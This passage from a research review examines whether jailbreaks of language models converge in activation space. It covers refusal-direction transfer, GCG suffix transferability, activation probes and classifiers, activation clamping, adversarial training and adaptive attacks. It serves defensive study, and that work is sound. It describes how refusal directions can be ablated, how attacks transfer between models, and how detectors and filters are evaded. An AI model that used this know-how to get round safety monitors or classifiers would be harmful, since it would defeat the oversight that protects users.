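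Two models may place the same inputs near each other in activation space, but this would be a weak basis for expecting jailbreaks to converge across them. A single direction in one model could still correspond to different directions in different parts of the other's activation space. A jailbreak vector that works for all requests in one model might then have no single counterpart in the other.

### Carrying a refusal direction into another model

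A more direct test is to translate a refusal direction from one model to another and see whether it still controls refusal. Researchers run both models on the same prompts and find the rotation Q (which may include a reflection) that minimizes

‖XQ − Y‖²

A rotation only turns the space, so a direction that works after rotation must have come from the first model. With a more flexible map, the second model's refusal direction could come from the map itself.

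In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, removing a model's own refusal direction raised its average compliance with plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%. Removing the refusal direction found in another pretraining run had almost no effect before that direction was rotated, but about 90% of the full effect afterwards. With a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts, it had only 4% of the full effect.

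The match may be less exact than this suggests. About half of the data used to fit the rotation came from formatting tokens that appear in every prompt. Without those tokens, the cosine between the rotated direction and the corresponding direction fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 in some of the models. Some rotated directions with a cosine of about 0.5 worked better than others above 0.9. The paper concludes that a rotation can carry the direction over to a second model, but that the rotated direction may not be the one that model itself uses.

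In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred harm detectors and refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. After rotation, a transformer's harm detector separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in a state-space model, but it scored below chance when the rotation was computed from mismatched prompts. On a difficult category of prompts that neither detector was trained on, the transferred detector scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of the state-space model's own detector. Removing a translated refusal direction made the receiving model comply about as often as removing its own did.

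These experiments suggest that the refusal direction has counterparts in other models. However, they translated directions computed from plain requests, and a jailbreak vector contains much more than its refusal component.

### Which models fail on the same jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar models have similar weaknesses. They ran 10,329 prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, on 20 openly available Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores, and the jailbreak counts as a success if the highest is at least 0.5.

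For each pair of models, the AUROC measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The models' similarity was measured from the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts.

Jailbreak strength predicted transfer well for every pair of highly similar models. For less similar pairs, it worked well in some cases and poorly in others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but it isn't necessary.

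This relationship may be weaker than it looks, because Angell and colleagues measured similarity at the network depth that best predicted transfer. Similar models also often share training data. In addition, some of the jailbreak strategies encode the request, so two models may resist the same prompts because neither can decode them.

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher), to make models more similar. Each student learned from its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and from 5,120 of its own refusals. The training data included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

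With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, distillation raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the two other pairs. In all three pairs, prompts that were strong jailbreaks on the distilled student scored higher on the teacher than those that were strong on the original student, at every strength threshold tested. GCG suffixes optimized on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimized on the original students.

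Distillation could also have improved these results because the extra refusals made the students harder to jailbreak. Only more powerful prompts would then still have counted as strong, and those would probably do better on any model. Angell and colleagues don't report a control for this, such as a student trained on its own harmless replies and the same refusals. They also note that transfer didn't rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. They suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

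### Why some GCG suffixes transfer

Similarity on harmless prompts doesn't show what a jailbreak does inside either model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined this for GCG in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

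They used three quantities to predict success. The starting refusal level is a · r, where a is the activation for the plain request and r is the model's refusal direction. If the suffix changes the activation to b, the other two are

push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of b − a at right angles to r

The table shows the coefficients when all three predictors were in the same regression. Each is the change in the log-odds of success when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. The first four rows are for transfer between requests within a model, and the last is for suffixes optimized with GCG on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen.

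| Model | Starting refusal level | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |

For Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. For Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 3, but this raised an average suffix's chance of working on an average request only from about 0.14% to about 0.4%. How similar two requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred between them.

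Push helped predict success in every model, which is consistent with the models sharing a kind of weakness. But this shows little more than a shared crossing, because a suffix that stops a model from refusing would normally lower its refusal component. The orthogonal shift is even less informative because it measures only distance, so two suffixes with the same value could move the activation in opposite directions.

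Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. None of the predictors was significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because so few suffixes worked in that direction.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues then tried to change the success rate by having a model rephrase the requests. The change in the starting refusal level correlated with the change in success rate in the expected direction, but weakly, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2.

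A second experiment added a reward for push to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the share of combinations that succeeded rose from 1.38% to 2.14%. In a smaller test, a reward for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. These are the best results from six reward strengths, so they probably overstate the benefit. The strongest rewards made the suffixes less successful than ordinary GCG's. Each test used a single model, so the regression is the only evidence on transfer between models.

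### Attacks on text and attacks on vectors

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks that change a model's input can transfer to other models, but attacks that change its internal representation transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

The first of their four settings is a mathematical proof. Suppose a model turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as f(x) = w · φ(x). A second model uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is the same, because Q cancels:

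(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Changing the input therefore affects both models equally. If an attacker instead adds the same vector δ to each model's representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). In the earlier example, w is (1, 0) and Q swaps the two coordinates, so adding δ = (−2.5, 0) lowers the first model's output by 2.5 and leaves the second's unchanged.

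For a random rotation in H dimensions, the share of the best attack's effect that carries over is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

In the second setting, image classification, Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes that fooled one network worked nearly as well on the others, but changes to the internal representations mostly failed to transfer, with occasional exceptions at the first layer.

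In the third case, language models, the attack on representations was a soft prompt, an embedding attack that places 80 optimized vectors before the request. Soft prompts rarely worked on other models, even those with vectors of the same size. For text attacks, Gupta and colleagues relied on an earlier study of GCG, so this part of the comparison mixes different models and measures.

The fourth is models that accept images as well as text. GCG suffixes optimized on two such models worked on 0% to 100% of requests in 14 others, and seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer jailbreak images between models of this kind. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to each model converting images into vectors in its own way, which makes an image behave like an attack on the representation. When they optimized the vectors after this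 conversion, the attacks did transfer. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the original distinction between attacks on the input and attacks on the representation, because pixels are also part of the input. Transfer may depend on whether two models process the altered part of the input in the same way.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the exception for aligned representations. They fine-tuned one Llama model on different datasets and saved 13 versions, and soft prompts transferred well among them. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Some of those high CKA values may be due to chance, because they used only 100 prompts.

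### What this means for discrete and continuous searches

A text attack adapts to each model automatically, because each model converts the words into its own embeddings. Suppose a suffix shifts model A's activations by Δ, and model B is a copy of A with its embeddings and activations rotated by Q⁻¹. The same suffix shifts B's activations by Q⁻¹Δ, which is the equivalent direction in B. An embedding attack might also shift A's activations by exactly Δ, giving a cosine of 1 with the suffix's shift. But its vectors are in A's coordinates, so copying them into B unchanged generally won't produce the equivalent shift.

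Discrete and continuous searches could therefore converge completely within one model and still differ in how well they transfer. A soft prompt's failure on a second model isn't evidence against convergence in the first. Defenders would also underestimate how much two models share if they judged it by whether soft prompts transfer.

A fairer test would first translate the continuous solution by fitting a rotation between the two models' token embeddings and applying it to the optimized vectors. If the translated attack worked, the difference in coordinates would have been the only obstacle. But it might well fail, because continuous solutions often stop working when rounded to real tokens, and a rotation fitted to real tokens may not be accurate elsewhere. Failure might mean that the attack depends on something particular to the first model. None of these studies tried this.

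### Identical training, different jailbreaks

The proof that input attacks transfer perfectly assumes that both models give the same answer to every prompt, which real models don't do even when trained on the same data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures the difference in 150 models with one billion parameters each. The models come from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and every run went through the same safety training twice with different random seeds. Each model answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The table shows how closely two models' compliance rates matched across these prompts, and how often the same attack template, out of 91, worked best on both.

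| What the two models share | Correlation of compliance rates | Same best template |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

Starting a new pretraining run made much more difference than changing the data. Even repeating a run with the same random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844. The judge mistook many refusals for compliance, but human labels on four of the models gave a similar pattern. With those labels, the average correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs on the same data.

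The refusal direction explains only part of these differences. If one model has a stronger refusal component than another on a given prompt, we would expect it to comply less often. At a fixed layer and position, the correlation between the difference in refusal component and the difference in compliance was 0.36 in the expected direction. It fell to 0.10 when the researchers used the layer and position that best controlled refusal in each model.

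Models can thus have matching refusal directions, at least after a rotation, and still differ in which prompts move them along those directions. It is unclear whether larger models agree more closely. The gap in agreement between models that share a run and models that share only the data was about 0.21 at 300 million parameters, slightly smaller at 150 million, and about 0.17 at one billion.

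## What convergence offers a defence against many attacks

Developers can train a model to refuse a known jailbreak, but new ones keep appearing. If different attacks converge inside the model, one defence might stop many of them, including some that nobody has tried. This argument depends on three premises: successful attacks pass through a common region of activation space (coverage), ordinary requests seldom enter that region (selectivity), and the region does not move after developers defend it (stability).

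A useful defence has to target a region of activation space that jailbreaks reach and ordinary requests don't. Refusing everything on the compliant side of the refusal boundary would stop every successful jailbreak, but it would also block every ordinary request. One candidate for a narrower region is the state in which the model represents a request as harmful and is about to answer it anyway. Chua and colleagues found that persona prompts leave the representation of harm active, so this region would include them. CodeAttack weakens that representation, so the region would miss it.

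A detector has to be very selective because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. If the model refuses every flagged request, then out of a million requests it refuses 95 of the 100 jailbreaks and about 10,000 ordinary requests, so about 99% of its refusals are mistakes.

### How closely jailbreaks resemble ordinary requests

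If a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, any region of activation space that contains it will probably also contain ordinary requests. Lin and colleagues found successful GCG and AutoDAN prompts about halfway between the harmful and harmless prompts, and LatentBreak is designed to move prompts toward the centre of the harmless ones.

Results from larger samples are somewhat better for defenders. In an earlier analysis with 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. About half of the jailbreaks then lay among the harmful prompts, although a straight line no longer separated the two groups. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) mapped prompts from nine attacks and found that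 optimized jailbreaks generally lay further from harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. But they used t-SNE maps, on which the distances between clusters mean little.

Jailbreaks may also produce different activations from harmless prompts only because they are written in unusual ways. Many are long and contain personas, code or nonsense, while the harmless prompts in research datasets tend to be short instructions. A detector trained on the two could learn to recognize length and style, and would then block harmless prompts from novelists and programmers.

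*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) gives some evidence for this worry. Kadali and Papalexakis could tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts by the activations of all eight models they tested, including base models, which have had no safety training, and a model whose refusal had been removed. A classifier that works on those models can't depend on a crossing from refusal to compliance, so it must be using something about the form or content of the prompts.

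### Detecting attacks from activations

The detector in *GUARD-SLM* takes the last token's activation at one layer, before the model starts to reply, and refuses if a classifier labels it malicious. The classifier compares the new activation h with stored training examples hᵢ:

score(h) = Σ cᵢ exp(−γ |h − hᵢ|²) + b

The coefficients cᵢ are positive for malicious examples and negative for harmless ones. Because the exponential shrinks with distance, the score approaches the constant b far from all the examples, so an attack in a new region gets the same default classification as any other unfamiliar prompt. This detector depends on attacks sharing a region, while a linear probe, whose score is w · h + b, only requires them to share a direction.

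On Llama 2 7B, the detector reduced the attack success rate to 0% for eight attacks and 0.74% for the ninth. This is less impressive than it looks because the activations that Mia and colleagues collected for their analysis included some from prompts produced by the same nine attacks. They leave unseen and adaptive attacks to future work. In a separate test, GCG succeeded on only 0.19% of requests against the undefended model, so the detector had almost no successful GCG attacks to stop. The comparison with other defences covers attack success and speed, but not how often each defence refuses harmless prompts.

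Linear probes are already part of a large commercial system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic uses one to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token t, the probe computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t joins the activations from every layer into one long vector. The training procedure averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single odd token can't raise an alarm.

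The probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with many harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat those as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. They set τ to 1. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe then pays almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

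This kind of probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

The probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, a language model that examines the text, and the system combines their scores:

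z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic could set the probe's threshold low because escalation alone doesn't affect the user. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month.

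Human testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The previous design, which had no probe, had five in 569,000 attempts. If the new system were no better, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would see one or none about 48% of the time. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the system is hard to break than that the probe made it harder.

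The results are only indirect evidence about convergence. The probe's training labels record whether an exchange contains harmful content, so the probe may work because successful attacks lead to similar answers, even if the prompts have little in common. Restricting the probe to weapons also helps it avoid flagging ordinary users, since few of them discuss weapons. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so the average refusal rate may understate how much the probe hinders people who work in those fields.

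The probe was worse at stopping attacks when it used fewer layers. When it used all of them, the attack success rate on about 7,000 recorded attempts was roughly 1.4%. This suggests that the shared signal is not confined to one layer, though a probe with more inputs could also do better for unrelated reasons.

Kadali and Papalexakis used detection to decide which layers to switch off. They arranged activations by prompt n, token position t and coordinate j, and approximated each value as a sum of 20 products:

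X(n, t, j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n) bᵣ(t) cᵣ(j)

One defence describes each prompt by 20 numbers, aᵣ(n), from which a classifier estimates the probability of a jailbreak at each layer. For a new prompt, the system skips any layer where that probability exceeds 0.7.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested the method on a Llama 3.1 8B model with its refusal removed, using 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts. Skipping layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of the harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 and preserved 92. They counted garbled replies as successful defences and did not report how many of the 100 jailbreaks worked on the unaltered model. The model had no refusal to restore, so the method may simply damage its processing of unusual prompts.

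The jailbreaks in the test came from the same collection as those in the training data, and neither set included GCG or PAIR. Most of the 22 failures were personas that the prompt repeatedly reinforced. Disrupting 6 of 100 harmless prompts would be a serious drawback in a public service, and the sample is small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 12%.

### Correcting activations at run time

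A defender can also push activations back instead of refusing. Ball and colleagues did this by subtracting jailbreak vectors, at some cost to general knowledge. Gao and colleagues' method, Activation Boundary Defense, doesn't need a vector for each attack. It limits how far any coordinate x of an activation can move from its average value μ, which they computed from 400 harmful requests:

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

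The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.2 hardly changes, while a coordinate of 6 becomes 1.99. Typical activations therefore change little, and extreme ones move into a box around the harmful average, where the model should be more likely to refuse.

An automatic search chose α, β and the layers to correct, balancing the number of blocked attacks against the number of altered layers. It chose mainly early and middle layers, such as 5 and 12 in Vicuna 7B. The tuning used only one attack, a universal GCG suffix, so the results on other attacks are a reasonable test of how well the defence covers attacks it wasn't tuned on. The table gives attack success rates on 50 requests. The reduction is (α₀ − α₁)/α₀, the measure Xu and colleagues recommend for defences, where α₀ and α₁ are the success rates without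 and with the defence.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, before and after | Reduction | Llama 2 7B, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96% → 0% | 100% | 50% → 0% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 94% → 56% | 40% | 2% → 0% | 100% |
| PAIR | 70% → 24% | 66% | 28% → 8% | 71% |
| DeepInception (a fixed template) | 90% → 42% | 53% | 26% → 0% | 100% |

The correction appears to transfer from GCG to quite different attacks, but only partly on Vicuna. Gao and colleagues' headline figure is that it blocks over 98% of attacks on average. This is close to the average for Llama 2, 98%, but the average for Vicuna is 69.5%. They suggest that Vicuna has a less clear boundary to enforce because its safety training was weaker.

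The Vicuna results also count against the idea of a closed safety region. Without the defence, most of the plotted jailbreaks lay outside the ball around the harmful prompts. With it, they all lay inside, yet more than half of the AutoDAN attacks still worked on Vicuna. Moving an activation into the usual range of harmful prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. On 1,000 varied instructions, Vicuna's average quality score went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, and the time per reply rose by about 0.5%. Another defence, which makes the model analyse the user's intention before replying, blocked every attack on Vicuna but lowered the quality score to 2.69 and nearly doubled the time per reply. The quality test is weak evidence of how the first defence handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, where false refusals are most likely.

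### Training against attacks

Adversarial training builds the defence into the model's weights. It alternates between finding inputs that break the model and adjusting the weights to resist them:

min over θ of the average over x of [max over x̂ in N(x) of loss(θ, x̂)]

Here θ is the model's weights and N(x) is the set of attacks on the request x that training covers. If attacks converge, training on a small set that takes little compute to search could protect against a much larger one.

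Methods differ in their choice of N. Continuous adversarial training moves the request's input vectors by up to a fixed distance, while latent adversarial training alters activations in later layers. Refusal-feature adversarial training, from Yu and colleagues, needs no search because it removes the refusal direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. This assumes that real attacks work by reducing the activation along that direction, so the training never simulates an attack that uses one of the independent directions Wollschläger and colleagues found.

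Circuit breakers, another training method, work on the activations behind harmful answers. The training pushes those activations away from their original directions and keeps activations on ordinary text close to where they were. If h₀ and h are the activations before and after training, the loss combines two terms:

c₁ max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + c₂ |h − h₀| on ordinary text

Like Anthropic's probe, this relies on harmful answers looking alike inside the model, whichever attack produced them.

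*MIXAT* (2025) tests whether training on continuous attacks also protects against discrete ones. Its own method, MixAT, first rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies and then searches for a continuous change to the rewritten version:

N(x) = {x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewriting of x and |δ| ≤ ε}

Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 40 requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These come from the XSTest benchmark and superficially resemble harmful requests.

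| Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Continuous attacks on inputs | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Latent attacks, published model | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent attacks, retrained | 37.5% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
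| MixAT with GCG examples | 7.5% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Training on continuous attacks protected well against GCG but not at all against PAIR. It also reduced AutoDAN's success rate from 22.5% to 0%. In the three other main models, the training also reduced GCG's success rate much more than PAIR's. GCG and AutoDAN lower the same kind of loss as the continuous attacks, and PAIR doesn't. Whether a search is discrete or continuous doesn't explain the difference in protection, since all three are discrete.

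This is some of the best evidence that continuous and token-swapping searches exploit overlapping weaknesses, although nobody compared their activations. The model had also become more cautious in general, since it refused half of the harmless requests, but that should have reduced PAIR's success as well.

Protection was weak in the reverse direction, as training on rewritten requests alone left GCG's success rate at 52.5%, only two requests away from the original 47.5%. Latent training protected Llama 3 against PAIR better than continuous training on inputs did. That would make sense if attacks were more alike in later layers than at the input, but the methods differ in other ways, and the results for Zephyr, another of the models, were mixed. The released latent model also performed much better than the one *MIXAT* trained with the published code.

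MixAT greatly improved protection against rewriting attacks, but GCG still succeeded on 9 of the 10 requests that at least one attack could break. Adding GCG examples to the training helped, but made it take nearly eight times as long. So training on one kind of attack doesn't fully protect against another, and including more kinds improves coverage.

The improvement came with a large loss of selectivity. MixAT reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 98% to 40%, and the model's score on a test of conversation fell from 73.3 to 55.6. Its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points, so most of the damage would not show up on a benchmark of general knowledge alone.

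MixAT normally updates its attacks as training changes the model. When it instead used attacks computed in advance on the original model, the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. A model can learn to resist the attacks that worked on an earlier version of it and remain vulnerable to nearby ones, which suggests that the weak region moves during training.

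### A limit on filters that rewrite prompts

Some defences change the prompt before the model receives it. Munshi and colleagues argue that no continuous filter of this kind can remove the harmful regions they mapped. Let f(x) be the harmfulness of the reply to prompt x, from 0 to 1, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below τ = 0.5. The argument makes three assumptions about f and the filter D:

- f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two prompts.
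- D is K-Lipschitz, so it stretches the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K.
- D leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.

Take an unsafe prompt x and the nearest point z on the edge of the safe set, where f(z) = τ. By continuity, D leaves z unchanged too. The filtered prompt D(x) therefore lies within K|x − z| of z, and

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK |x − z|

A continuous filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave the unsafe prompts closest to them almost unchanged.

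The guarantee weakens quickly with distance from the safe set. Munshi and colleagues tested three filters on Llama 3 8B: one that screens out improbable text, one that paraphrases, and one that rewrites prompts according to written principles. They estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13 to 23. With those values, the right-hand side of the bound is negative once x is more than about 0.006 from the safe set, while each cell of their map is 0.04 wide. Their finding of zero violations shows very little, because a harm score can't be negative and so almost any result would satisfy the bound.

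Munshi and colleagues give a stronger condition, G > ℓ(K + 1), under which a region is certain to stay harmful. G is the margin by which the region's harm scores exceed τ, and ℓ is how steeply harm changes between a prompt and its filtered version. They estimated G at 0.375. To meet this condition even for the filter with the smallest K, ℓ would have to be below 0.027, about 250 times smaller than their estimate of L.

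Of the cells that had been harmful before filtering, 76.5% stayed harmful under the screening filter, 70.0% under paraphrasing and 27.3% under rewriting by principles. Rewriting by principles thus removed most of the harmful area that the search had found, although the test doesn't show how much it harmed ordinary use. Among the cells that still contained a prompt after filtering, 89% to 94% remained harmful, depending on the filter, but this range understates the filters' effect because it leaves out the many cells they emptied.

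Real defences can also break the assumptions. A paraphraser changes safe prompts too, and a detector that refuses above a threshold makes the kind of jump that the argument excludes. Adversarial training is outside the argument's scope because it changes f.

### When attackers adapt

Most of the tests above used attacks that existed before the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

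A map of successful attacks on an undefended model shows where searches go when nothing discourages them, so the convergence it shows may not be stable once a defence is added. Searches may pass through a region because every jailbreak must, or only because it is the easiest route. Blocking the region gives lasting protection only in the first case, and the two cases look identical until someone blocks it. Testing on families of attack withheld from training can't distinguish them either if those attacks also took the easiest route.

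The earlier two-dimensional example shows how a loss of stability can become a loss of selectivity. The model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 1, ordinary answered prompts lie within 1 unit of (0, 0), and two searches end at (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). A detector that refuses when the second coordinate is above 1.5 or below −1.5 stops both searches without refusing any ordinary prompts. An attacker who knows about the detector can aim for (0.5, 1.2) instead. If the defender lowers the limit to 1, the attacker can move to (0.5, 0.8), which lies among the ordinary prompts, so the defender can't block it without refusing some of them.

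Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be true when the weights and the probe are secret. On open models, however, searches can target activations directly, and Wollschläger and colleagues used their version of GCG to suppress a direction they had chosen in advance. Anthropic also noted in its earlier work that probes needed further testing against adaptive attacks.

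Attacks are more likely to keep landing in a defended region if leaving it defeats the attacker's purpose. Content detectors have some of this advantage, because a harmful answer has to contain harmful information in some form. Attackers can disguise that information, but the disguise may make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on difficult science questions, using two attacks that had evaded Anthropic's previous classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the attacks, 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. The researchers were worried by the size of the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

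## Predicting attacks that have not been invented

Predicting a new attack could mean predicting where its activations will end up, what its text will look like, or whether an existing detector will catch it. Convergence is most relevant to predicting the activations. It helps little in predicting the text, because very different inputs can produce similar activations. Detection also depends on the detector's training data and threshold, so a detector can miss an attack even if researchers correctly predicted where its activations would end up.

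The cosines between known jailbreak vectors limit how well we can predict a new one. Suppose n known families of attack have jailbreak vectors of equal length, and every pair of vectors, including pairs with the new family's, has a cosine of c. The best guess at the new vector then points along the average of the known ones, and it accounts for a fraction

n c² / (1 + (n − 1)c)

of the new vector's squared length. Ball and colleagues found average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66 in their four main models, which for twelve known families gives 45% to 63%. Collecting more families would help only a little. With c = 0.5, the fraction is 25% for one known family and 46% for twelve, and it can never exceed 50%. At 46%, the predicted endpoint is still wrong by 73% of the length of the shift.

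Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new family resembles the old ones as much as they resemble one another. Part of the old families' resemblance to one another may come from subtracting the same plain requests.

*Steering Beyond the Support* tries to predict the endpoints of jailbreak searches by simulating jailbroken activations without any knowledge of jailbreak strategies. It then trains a defence against those activations. Researchers could test such predictions by comparing the simulated activations with those of attacks published later.

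### Why random splits flatter a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a random sample of prompts held out of training. Every family of attack then appears in both the training and the test data, often with the same template, so the detector can score well by recognizing templates. In a proper test, researchers withhold a whole family of attacks, both during training and when choosing the layer and threshold. They can also withhold every attack that appeared after a given date, which is closer to a defender's real situation.

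Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks from the families in its training data and 40% of those from a withheld family. Testing on a random split would give 95%. If the withheld family grows to 30% of all attacks, the detector catches 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%. An attacker who uses only that family does much better than this average suggests. Over three independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one prompt past the detector is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, compared with 14% for a known family.

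Adding more prompts from the same families doesn't make the estimate for a new family much more reliable, because ten thousand prompts from ten families still provide only ten observations of how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of attack.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) tested a text classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions that try to override those of an application's developer. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on a random split, though about 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% that would come from labeling every prompt malicious. The classifier caught only 18.2% of the withheld prompts that encoded or disguised their text.

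The withheld attacks weren't especially hard to detect. Adding 24 examples of two of the withheld types to the training data raised performance on a subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A defender who sees a new family of attacks early may therefore be able to cover it quickly, but this result doesn't show that the defender could have predicted it.

Activation probes also do worse on datasets they were not trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time from training and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. Some of it may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which need not be on the same scale.

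Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right answer by recognizing the dataset. Another classifier identified the dataset from the model's internal features 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that Fomin flagged as shortcuts lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. These shortcuts are a plausible but unproven cause of the gap.

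### Probes that meet an unfamiliar attack

Fomin's datasets mostly differ in source, and several can contain the same kind of attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested unfamiliar attacks more directly. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether each attempt would succeed. For familiar attacks, the probes were over 80% accurate in three of the five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

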